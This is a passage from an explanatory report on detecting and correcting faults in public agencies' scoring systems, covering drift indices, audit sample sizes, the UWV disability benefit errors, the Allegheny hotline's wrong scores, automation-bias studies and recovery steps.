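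Teams also struggled with false alarms. One team treats a change as important only if several signals move together, such as more blank values and a shift in predictions. This should work well for faults in the data, but an agency that copied the rule could miss a mistyped threshold, which changes the number of flags but not the inputs or scores.

### The population stability index

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. A common measure of drift in outputs is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit scores. Staff divide the scores into bands and compare the share of cases in each band with the share they expected:

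index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is a band's expected share, a is its actual share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so their product is positive either way. Growth in one band therefore cannot cancel out shrinkage in another, and the index is zero only when every actual share equals the expected share.

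Suppose an agency expects half of its claims to be low-risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and this month's shares are different:

| Band | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 30% | 28% | −0.02 | −0.069 | 0.001 |
| High | 20% | 12% | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.041 |
| Index | | | | | 0.060 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 is treated as a reason to act. This agency's index is 0.06, so it would receive no warning, even though its high-risk group has shrunk by two fifths. With 10,000 claims a month, that is a drop from 2,000 high-risk claims to 1,200. If a fault caused the drop, investigators would miss about 800 claims a month they should have reviewed.

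In the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use these cutoffs without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend on the number of cases. With three bands and a reliable baseline, the probability that chance alone pushes the index above x is roughly e^(−nx/2), where n is the number of cases and e is now the constant 2.718. At an office with 50 claims a week, chance would push the index above 0.1 in about 8% of weeks. With 10,000 claims a week, chance would practically never push it even to 0.06.

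A large agency could therefore set a much lower cutoff, but it would then get alarms for every school holiday and rent increase. One participant told Leest and colleagues about such figures, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." There is no formula for how large a change matters, so the agency has to decide, for example, how many missed high-risk claims it will accept before someone investigates.

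The index works well for sudden faults that affect many people. In the earlier trial of the copying program, the share of flagged claims rose from 2% to 29%. With two bands, flagged and not flagged, that gives an index of 0.81.

The index works less well when the fault affects a small group. Suppose only 5% of tenants have weekly wages, and the lost pay period raises the share of them who are flagged from 2% to 90%. Among all tenants, the share rises from 2% to 6.4%, and the index is only 0.05. For tenants with weekly wages alone, the index is above 5. Participants in four of the focus groups split their figures by group, such as country or type of customer. An agency could do the same by district, employer or pay period, although each extra group makes a false alarm more likely.

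Some errors leave the index at zero. If a matching fault swaps the files of 500 low-risk tenants with those of 500 high-risk tenants, all 1,000 have the wrong score, but the index doesn't change because every band is still the same size.

### When the baseline is already wrong

Agencies may take the expected shares from the first few months after launch. Suppose a correct program would put 20% of people in the high band, but a coding error puts 35% there from the first day. The agency records 35% as the expected share. A year later the actual share is still 35%, so the band contributes (0.35 − 0.35) × ln(0.35/0.35), which is zero.

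Drift monitoring therefore cannot find a fault present since launch, like the swapped formulas in OxRec. The first alarm might come when a programmer fixes the error. The share of people in the high band then falls from 35% to 20%, and if everyone else is in a second band, the index rises to about 0.115.

A baseline from outside the live system, such as OxRec's validation study, can expose an old fault. But the people in such a study may differ from the agency's own clients, so a gap between the baseline and the live scores could reflect that difference instead of a fault. Comparing each month with the one before is worse, because a sudden fault triggers only one alarm, and if nobody acts on it, the faulty scores become the new baseline.

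A change in outputs is also weak evidence of a change in accuracy. If a large factory closes, more tenants will have high rents and low wages, and the housing agency will flag more of them even though its software works as before. The number of flags may also stay the same while more of the flagged tenants are honest, because the formula has become a poorer guide to who is hiding income. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of their 94 sources covered monitoring for this kind of change, known as concept drift. To detect it, an agency needs to know the truth about individual cases.

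### Complaints, overrides and late outcomes

Some of that truth comes from people who object. Participants in five of the seven focus groups relied on colleagues or business partners to notice strange results, and sometimes heard about them through "an angry phone call". An agency can count such reactions, including how often officials reject a flag and claimants appeal. It helps to count informal complaints too, because in HMRC's child benefit rollout telephone calls rose sharply while formal complaints did not.

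People object to a decision only if they know about it, can tell that it is wrong and have something to gain. A claimant who is paid too much has little reason to report the error, and a man whose risk score is too high may never see it. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the scores are good or that officials accept them without question.

Actual outcomes are better evidence, but they can arrive very late. Suppose a risk tool gives everyone in one band a 30% chance of reoffending within two years, and 40% of them do. With 100 people, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 4.6 points, so a gap of ten points would be fairly convincing evidence that the tool's estimate is too low. If the tool puts 50 people a month in this band, the agency will have complete outcomes for the first 100 after 26 months. By then the tool will have produced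 1,300 estimates that are too low.

Other outcomes are never observed because the agency acted on the score. If a caseworker visits a family with a high score and no harm follows, the agency can't tell whether the visit prevented the harm or the score was wrong. In fraud checks, the agency lacks outcomes for the claims it did not flag. Suppose the housing agency investigates its 200 flagged claims and finds undeclared income in 100. It learns that half of its flags were right, but not how many of the 9,800 unflagged claims are fraudulent. If the rate were 1%, there would be 98.

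Two of the teams that Leest and colleagues spoke to solve this with a control group, whose predictions the company does not act on. Others said regulations or business risk ruled this out. A child protection agency could hardly withhold visits from flagged children to see what happens. The housing agency could more easily investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, although this takes staff time and intrudes on people nobody suspects.

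### How many cases should an audit include?

In a random audit, staff draw cases by lot, whatever their scores, and work out the correct result again from the original records. It does not need a baseline or a complaint, so it can find a fault that has been there since launch. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one wrong output is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

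If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These sample sizes are about the same for an agency with 50,000 outputs and one with five million, provided the sample is a small part of the total.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, an error rate of 5% is effectively 2.5%, and the agency needs 119 cases. If they cannot recognise the error at all, no sample is large enough. The warehouse worker's file contains the same mistake as her score, so a reviewer would need to see her payslip to detect it.

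If the agency finds one error in 59 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. Staff have to find out how the error happened, because it may be a single slip or the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of people. If they find no errors in 59 cases, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, but they would often find none even if the rate were 2%.

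An agency can check a much smaller sample if it suspects where the problem is. Suppose tenants with weekly wages make up 5% of claimants, one in five of their scores is wrong, and all other scores are correct. The error rate across all claimants is then 1%, so the agency would need to check 299 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it sampled only tenants with weekly wages, it would need to check 14.

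An audit of May's cases cannot reveal a fault that begins in June, so the timing of checks also matters. An agency that checks 15 cases every week will have examined 60 within four weeks of a new fault. That gives it a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of outputs.

### Reassuring figures at UWV

For years, staff at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, checked samples of cases and found large numbers of errors in disability benefits for employees, while the agency stated in its annual reports that nearly 100% of payments were correct. No AI caused the errors, which were largely human and procedural. Staff used more than ten partly outdated computer systems, retyped figures from one into another and did some calculations in spreadsheets they had made themselves. Still, an agency monitoring software would also use the signals that failed at UWV.

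The most detailed account is Algemene Rekenkamer's *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025) ("Errors in disability benefits"), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit. A UWV doctor first judges what work a person can still do. A second specialist estimates how much earning capacity the person has lost, and a third employee works out the "daily wage", the earlier earnings that determine the size of the benefit. UWV's own reviewers then re-examined a sample of these assessments:

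| Year | Correct | Could not be determined | Wrong | Cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 2,376 |
| 2020 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 723 |
| 2021 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 183 |
| 2022 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 240 |
| 2023 | 52% | 25% | 23% | 114 |
| 2024 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 132 |

UWV's standard was 95% correct. The years are not strictly comparable, because the size and make-up of the samples changed, as did the people checking them. The Court of Audit nevertheless calls the rise worrying. It mainly blames the pandemic, when UWV cut back these checks, staff worked at home with less help from colleagues, and new employees received less training.

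Not every error in the table changed a payment. For the daily wage alone, UWV estimates mistakes in about 32,770 of the 252,081 benefits it awarded from 2020 to 2024, or 13%, with a range of 5.6% to 15.5%. At least 16,385 people received too little, by an average of €2,745 over the whole period, and at least 12,000 received too much.

The figure of nearly 100% came from a separate check for the annual accounts, which counted only the amount of money that was wrong. A benefit of €1,000 that was €10 too high therefore counted as 99% correct. The check generally included only errors that had arisen in the reporting year, although most people had received their benefit for longer. It did not count poorly supported medical assessments as errors.

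A hypothetical example shows how small these rules can make errors look. Suppose a tenth of all benefit money goes to people whose benefit began this year, 13% of those benefits are wrong, and each is wrong by 5%. Then 0.1 × 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.065%, of the money counts as wrong, so the agency can report that more than 99.9% is correct. Both UWV's board and the responsible minister found the actual figure reassuring. In later written answers, the Algemene Rekenkamer said that the figure poorly reflects the number of errors and that the minister was looking into more meaningful figures.

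Other signals did not reveal the mistakes either. Claimants did not object more often after 2020, most likely because the rules are so complicated that they could hardly check their own benefit. Their objections were usually about how disabled UWV considered them, not about the amount. Employees did not notice that they were making more mistakes. The software for calculating the daily wage displayed warnings, but for years some of them concerned data that did not need checking, because nobody had updated the warnings when the rules changed. Staff who see many pointless warnings are likely to pay less attention to the useful ones.

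The sample checks, however, had found wrong assessments. At an error rate of 29%, a sample of nine cases has a 95% chance of including a wrong one, and UWV checked 183 in 2021. But the samples were too small to show which errors occurred in which district, so managers could not tell what caused them or how much money was involved. In up to 29% of the files, the reviewers could not follow the specialists' reasoning well enough to judge it, so the share of wrong assessments in the 2022 sample could have been anywhere from 34% to 63%.

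The auditors' view of the board's role changed during the investigation. In its interim findings of April 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote that UWV's error detection systems "failed to go off" and that the board had received little information about the accuracy of payments. According to the final report, UWV's financial controllers had told the board about rising error rates at a meeting in September 2021, and again in March and April 2022. The board then called preventing errors a high priority but did not discuss it again until October 2023.

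People inside UWV described the findings as small or administrative errors. After the press reported the problem in June 2024, the chair of the board told the minister that the reports concerned administrative quality, not the assessments. The final report is more convincing on this point because it gives dates and quotes from the meetings. It suggests that UWV's main problem was how it responded to the warnings it had.

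UWV has accepted much of the criticism. Its spokesperson told Computable, a Dutch technology news site, that cutting the checks had left the agency with too little insight into quality and that UWV had not taken the warnings seriously enough. UWV is now rechecking about 43,000 benefits.

### Evidence that monitoring works

Few researchers have measured how well monitoring performs in live systems. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Of those, 45 have no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

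The reviewers searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They screened 6,860 distinct items, kept 60 and found another 34 by following references. They included only sources in English and left out methods with no sign of practical use. Of the 94 sources, 39 are websites for monitoring tools, so it is not surprising that so many lack an evaluation. The lack of evaluations does not show that the tools fail, but an agency that buys one of them will usually have little independent evidence of how many faults it catches.

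None of the sources covers a whole system. The reviewers divide a system into five layers (data preparation, the model, the steps an AI agent takes, the computers, and the application in which people use the results), and eight sources cover four of them. This matters a little less for ordinary scoring systems, which have no agent layer. But gaps between layers do matter in practice. Participants in four of the focus groups said they could not tell whether an alert was serious when a different team ran the previous step and did not monitor it. Public agencies often depend on records from other agencies, and those records are presumably even harder to monitor.

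Bajaj (2026), in the August 2026 preprint *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The 53% excludes 14 invented incidents in the preprint, which Bajaj assembled from anonymised company experiences.

The 36 real incidents come from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company reports and the press. They are not a random sample, and the selection could bias the result in either direction. A fault that an alarm exposes within an hour rarely ends up in court, so such lists underrepresent failures that monitoring caught. They also omit failures that nobody has discovered yet. At least one case, the accounting software that led to the wrongful prosecution of British sub-postmasters, was not an AI system in any usual sense.

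The 53% is also partly a result of the definitions. Bajaj classes failures of the evaluation process itself as silent by definition, and these make up five of the 19 silent incidents. Excluding them leaves 31 incidents, of which 14 (45%) were silent.

Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second expert labelled the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed every time, but did not label whether the failures were silent. The figure therefore suggests that silent failures are common among serious public incidents, but it is weaker evidence of their share in any agency.

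Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a known check would have caught if installed. Bajaj judged most incidents to be of the second kind in three of the six classes, including outdated documents in retrieval and unannounced changes to a provider's model.

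## Do human reviewers notice wrong scores?

HM Revenue & Customs and the US Department of Veterans Affairs both answered criticism by saying that staff, not software, had made the final decisions. That defence assumes that people will recognise a wrong output or decide correctly despite it, but often they do neither. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead an official to act on a false flag (an error of commission) or to ignore a serious case because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

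Most research on automation bias uses experiments with invented or altered advice. Evidence from real cases is rarer, but a fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced thousands of wrong scores, and researchers could later examine what staff had done.

### Wrong zeros in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score for the whole family. If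 any child's placement score is 18 or more, a mandatory flag also appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

The models use records of earlier child-welfare contacts, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. After the launch, some live database queries returned zero when the records contained other values. A parent with three earlier contacts, for example, could appear to have none. The score still fell between 1 and 20, so it looked ordinary to the worker.

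Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score on the worker's screen with the score the models give with the right inputs. They examined 10,946 reports, known as referrals, from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out referrals without a score and those in which workers had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

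The published counts add up to only 2,458 scores that were exactly right, or 22%, with 5,836 too low and 2,652 too high. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 had none. A few of these differences arose only because the county learned more about the adults in a case after the call. Most of the errors were small, and the score was off by more than five points in only 10% of cases.

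### What the hotline workers did

Suppose two families should both score 15, but the screen shows 10 for one of them. Workers who simply followed the screen would investigate that family less often than the other. Fogliato and colleagues compared such cases, controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

Among cases that should have received the same score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score was understated as when it was correct. If workers investigated half of the correctly scored cases, they would investigate about 63% of the understated ones. Workers investigated cases that should have had a mandatory flag about equally often whether or not the flag appeared.

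The researchers also looked at the outcomes of investigations, counting a decision to investigate as justified if the county then offered the family services or reopened an earlier case. The odds of this were about 2.8 times as high for investigated cases with understated scores.

An earlier version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), used a somewhat different sample and grouped cases by the score shown on the screen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those with scores that were too low, but only about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

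There is less evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high. They investigated these cases slightly more often than correctly scored ones, although the investigations were no less likely to prove justified. A wrongly displayed mandatory flag may have influenced them more. Workers seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations seemed to lead to services less often. But there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

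The earlier version described the same problem more favourably. Workers had investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Both accounts can be true, because workers may reject wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigate some wrongly flagged cases they would otherwise have closed.

### What the Allegheny study can establish

Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the workers avoided errors of omission. The study shows that the workers did not blindly follow the scores on the screen, but it cannot show how well they corrected them.

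The workers were probably responding to a danger that even the correct score did not capture, because they investigated the second kind of family in the example more often than the first. If they had only recognized and corrected for the errors, they would have investigated both kinds equally often. Without the fault that lowered the scores, they might have investigated even more families of the second kind.

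This uncertainty remains because the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of an error from other facts about the case. One likely reason is that a false zero changes the score only if the true value is not zero, so families with long histories were more exposed. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate the wrong scores it would have given families reported before August 2016. The outcomes also cover only families whom workers chose to investigate, which leaves out any dangerous case they wrongly closed.

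The workers' decisions also did not expose the fault. The county discovered it some time after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had shown the inputs, which implies that workers did not detect it. The county fixed a more visible problem within four months, in which newborns had been getting a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the workers did fairly well. First, the workers had heard the call and could still open the original records, which showed the earlier contacts correctly. Second, many had learned to make these decisions without a score, so they knew how to read the records. Someone hired after August 2016 might not have learned this. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers based them on the data and conversations with county staff and could not test them.

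### Experiments with wrong scores

People are worse at noticing wrong scores in experiments that give them little other information. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises tests in which paid online participants read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants and predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, or whether a borrower would default. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate in almost every version of the test. But they could not reliably judge how good the scores or their own predictions were, and in all but one case they did not adjust their reliance on the tool to how well it performed.

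In another online experiment, researchers altered the scores that COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, had given 40 real defendants. They lowered the scores by up to three points for one group of participants and raised them by up to three for another. On average, the first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 and the second at 5.96. This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. The participants had no case files, so someone who doubted a score could only guess how far off it was.

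Trained professionals who can see the evidence sometimes still make such mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each image. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

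| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the images wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. The percentages may be different in a hospital, because the system was simulated and almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong. A working tool should make far fewer mistakes, and it is unclear whether that would make doctors more or less careful.

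### Advice from language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a public agency's work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid rules, such as whether a particular client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered alone, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

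| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised the caseworkers' average accuracy, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often did not know the answer. But on the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds, for instance from 75% to 25%, so some clients would have received wrong advice from a caseworker who would have answered correctly alone. An agency that looked only at the averages would miss these errors and conclude that a chatbot with many wrong answers was helpful.

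The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. When the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, though the control group managed just 22%. They had trouble telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, but they did not trust it too much in general. A general warning to be sceptical might therefore have made them reject more good answers as well as more bad ones.

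Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google, other chatbots or similar help. In an office, a caseworker with enough time could look up the rule and might catch more mistakes. But a client's question does not come with four or five possible answers, one of which is correct.

Studies of other tasks support the idea that checking matters more than general trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more, or said they were more familiar with them, were less likely to end up with the right answer.

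The way software presents its advice can also help people notice its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested language-model assistance for people who were reporting illegal online content and had to choose which law applied. One version gave conventional explanations of the AI's answer. Another used "evaluative AI", which generally sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version chose the correct law 28 percentage points more often.

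People in that experiment found near misses much harder to correct than answers that were clearly out of place. This suggests that reviewers will struggle to catch silent failures, which by definition look normal. A hotline worker can tell that a score of 0 is impossible, but a 10 that should be a 15 looks fine.

Research on doctors gives mixed results. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a randomised trial found that physicians' diagnoses were biased towards a language model's advice even when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The doctors who received it evidently did not copy it wholesale, but the trial did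 not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who decided | What they had besides the output | Response to wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Trained staff with real cases | The call and the original records | Investigated understated cases more often |
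| Bail and loan predictions | Paid online participants | A short profile | Did not adjust reliance to the tool's accuracy |
| Mammograms | Radiologists | The image that the AI had supposedly read | Made many more mistakes, especially if inexperienced |
| Food-aid questions | Caseworkers | Their own knowledge | Lost two thirds of their accuracy on easy questions |

The hotline workers had information that the tool lacked. A caller may describe an injury or sound frightened, and no database query can turn what the worker hears into a zero. The radiologists had only the same image as the AI, so when they disagreed with it, they had only their own reading to weigh against its output. The food-aid caseworkers had nothing to consult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder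 to verify.

Some of the difference also comes from how the researchers measured success. The experiments compared answers with a known truth, or changed the score and kept everything else the same. The Allegheny study compared groups of families who differed in other ways, and no one knows which families truly needed an investigation. It examined real decisions, but it provides weaker evidence about the effect of a wrong score.

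Whether a score is too high or too low may also affect how reviewers respond. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of Maryland courts, where people had made arithmetic mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. The hotline workers, by contrast, resisted scores that were too low. Perhaps each group looked harder at the mistake it feared more, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger. If so, a fraud investigator may be slow to question a mistaken fraud flag.

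### The coin toss at the Dutch probation service

Dutch probation officers were in some ways well placed to notice OxRec's wrong scores. Before filling in the tool, they collected information about a person's work, housing and attitude. Their training material described the result as only a supplement, which they could depart from. But the inspection report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes several ways in which the probation service pushed them to accept the result.

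An internal training podcast told officers not to dismiss OxRec and said their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It advised them to use OxRec and their judgement together, but an officer who believed the comparison would have had little reason to trust her own doubts about a score.

The podcast also discussed what an officer could do when OxRec put someone at low risk and she thought the risk was medium. She could check whether the percentage was only a point or two away from the medium range and adjust her professional judgement accordingly. The faulty program's percentages were too inaccurate for this check, because the errors for general reoffending averaged about five or six points in the inspectors' simulation.

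The software automatically copied OxRec's percentage and risk category into the report, then immediately prompted the officer for a final judgement. The inspectors saw a risk that this order would anchor the officer's judgement to OxRec's result. Officers who departed from that result also had to give reasons.

Five officers told the inspectors that, in practice, OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, meant they had to think and justify less, and could tip the balance in doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to give full reasons for their assessment and could certainly depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to establish how common these habits were.

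In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78% of cases. An earlier study by VU University Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record most influenced officers' overall judgement, and that OxRec was the strongest factor for violent reoffending. These findings alone do not prove automation bias, because officers may rely on the same facts as the tool and might have reached the same conclusions without it.

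The inspectors also concluded that the service had not explained OxRec well enough for officers to know which people it scored less reliably. For example, an officer who knew that OxRec did not account for severe mental illness could have given its score less weight when assessing someone with psychosis. But an ordinary explanation of the method would not have revealed the swapped formulas, because it would have described how the developers intended the program to work.

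Officers' disagreements with OxRec might have revealed the wrong scores. Officers departed from the tool in 22% of cases, which is more than 9,500 a year at about 43,500 assessments. The swap made scores too high for people who had never been detained and too low for long-term prisoners. If officers' own judgements were at least somewhat accurate, officers should have gone below the score more often in the first group and above it more often in the second. Each officer saw only her own cases, but someone who sorted all the departures by length of detention could have looked for that pattern.

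### Conditions for useful human review

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that did not pass through the same faulty step as the score. For the warehouse worker in the housing example, that evidence is a payslip. HMRC's staff lacked such evidence when they suspended child benefit without first checking the payroll. The reviewer also needs time to examine the evidence and the ability to act on it before the decision takes effect.

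It seems sensible for officials to record their own view before they see the score, although Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with this method. The agency can then compare the first view with the final decision to see how far the software changed it. The Dutch probation service cannot make this comparison for its 78%. Agencies could also ask for brief reasons in a sample of cases where the official followed the score, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option.

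Explanations need more caution because they can also mislead reviewers. If the screen shows "earlier contacts: 0", a worker who has just read about three contacts may spot the fault, but another may accept the zero and never open the records. Displaying the inputs is therefore most useful if each one links to its source and the agency expects staff to check the most important ones. New staff should also practise on cases without a score, so they learn to read the records themselves.

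An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong outputs by mixing some into a set of old or invented cases that affect nobody, as Gosciak and colleagues did. Suppose the housing agency gives its investigators 100 such cases with wrong flags, and they reject 60 of the flags. At that rate, they would miss about 200 of 500 similar false flags from the real system. The true number could be higher, because investigators may be more careful during a test than when they are busy.

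Even reviewers who reject most false flags may treat each one as an isolated mistake, as the hotline workers apparently did. They need a simple way to report a suspicious score, and someone has to compare the reports across offices and groups of people. Random audits are still needed to find errors that no reviewer recognises.

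## How are failures contained and past decisions corrected?

After an audit, an alarm or a suspicious reviewer reveals a fault, the agency has to prevent further wrong decisions and correct those it has already made. The table shows the steps for the hypothetical housing agency, where the pay period was lost and the software read weekly wages as monthly, so it flagged honest tenants.

| Step | What the housing agency does | What can happen if it skips the step |
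|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the system | Stops withholding payments because of a flag | More tenants lose money every day |
| Switch to a fallback | Has investigators read payslips instead | Claims pile up |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the program, settings, logs and payroll files, and halts routine deletion | The repair overwrites the traces of the fault |
| Find the first wrong output | Traces it to the night of the update | Staff recheck too few claims, or far too many |
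| Identify affected cases | Lists every weekly-paid tenant scored since that night | Some tenants stay under suspicion |
| Recalculate | Scores them again with the pay period restored | Staff have to guess whom the fault harmed |
| Correct decisions | Closes investigations and pays what it withheld | The file shows a correct score and a wrong decision |
| Notify people | Writes to the tenants and to any office that received the flag | Another office keeps acting on the old flag |
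| Verify the repair | Repeats its known-answer tests and checks a sample of corrected claims | The repair introduces a new fault |

The steps can overlap. If most flags on weekly-paid tenants are obviously wrong, the agency can restart all their payments at once and recalculate afterwards. It may also be able to leave the system on for everyone else, but only once staff are sure which tenants the fault affects.

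### Fallback, rollback and trusted copies

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version that worked. The housing agency can reinstall the copying program it used before the update, and new claims will score correctly from that night. The agency must also copy the payroll files again, because the old program does not restore the pay period in records the new one has already damaged.

Restoring an earlier version fails when no earlier version was correct. The Dutch probation service's program had contained the swapped OxRec formulas since 2018, so any older version would have had the same fault. The service could only repair the program or assess people in some other way. An earlier version may also no longer work, for example because a provider has withdrawn the language model it used.

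After a security breach, the agency needs a copy of its files that the intruder could not have altered. Suppose an intruder got in on 1 March and the agency finds out on 1 June. If it keeps backups for 30 days, all of them date from after the break-in and may contain the intruder's changes. The agency needs a copy from February that it stored out of the intruder's reach, and it should check the files against hashes or signatures that it kept elsewhere. Services Australia learned of its intruder after twelve weeks, so 30 days of backups would not have been enough there either.

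Restoring the February copy also removes three months of genuine changes, such as new claims and pay rises. Staff cannot tell which entries in the breached database the intruder altered, so they have to reload the genuine changes from payroll files and application forms instead of copying them back. Before doing so, they must close the route the intruder used and replace passwords and keys, or the intruder could alter the records again.

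A breach may also affect other organisations that rely on the system. After a breach at the Dutch public prosecution service in July 2025, an external commission had to examine both the response and the effect on partner bodies, according to 1848.nl's *Reactie op het rapport ICT-inbreuk Openbaar Ministerie* (2026).

### Records needed for recalculation

An agency can recalculate an old score only if it kept certain records at the time.

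| Record | Example | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The payroll file as the employer sent it | Working out the correct score |
| Version | The copying program and formula in use that night | Showing which scores the fault affected |
| Settings | The threshold of 60 and the default pay period | Telling whether a flag would have appeared |
| Output | The 85 on the investigator's screen | Measuring how far off the score was |
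| Action taken | The date and amount of each withheld payment | Knowing what to reverse |

Correcting a past decision requires the inputs as they were before the faulty step. If the housing agency kept only its own copy of the warehouse worker's record, with 400 in the wage field and a blank pay period, the repaired software still couldn't identify 400 as a weekly wage. The agency can't rely on today's payroll file instead, because she may have had a pay rise since. For a language model, the agency needs the exact text it sent, including the system prompt and any retrieved passages, along with the model's answer.

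Stored outputs also help to date a fault. Suppose the agency has 1,000 days of scores and does not know when they went wrong. Staff can recalculate one weekly-paid tenant's score from day 500. If the stored score was correct, the fault began later, and they try day 750. About ten such checks narrow it down to a single day. Each check has to use a tenant whom the fault would affect, since a monthly-paid tenant's score is correct both before and after the fault began. The method also works only if the fault persists once it begins, so it is unreliable for an intermittent chip fault or a threshold that an intruder changed and later restored.

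A wrong score calls for a new decision only if it changed what happened to the applicant. Suppose 500 weekly-paid tenants applied after the update, and the faulty program flagged 450 of them when a correct one would have flagged 10. All 500 scores are wrong, but only 440 tenants were flagged in error. The agency has to find which of those 440 had their payments withheld, because an investigator may already have rejected some of the flags.

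### Three responses

| | OxRec | British child benefit | Dutch disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management learned of the problem | July 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | September 2021 |
| What stopped | Use of the tool, on 12 February 2026 | New enquiries, at the end of October 2025 | Nothing; UWV kept paying benefits |
| Past cases under review | None announced | All 23,794 | 43,000 of 252,000 at first, later 73,000 |
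| Payments to people affected | None announced | Backdated benefit, and compensation for a few | Back payments from autumn 2026 |

### OxRec's seven months

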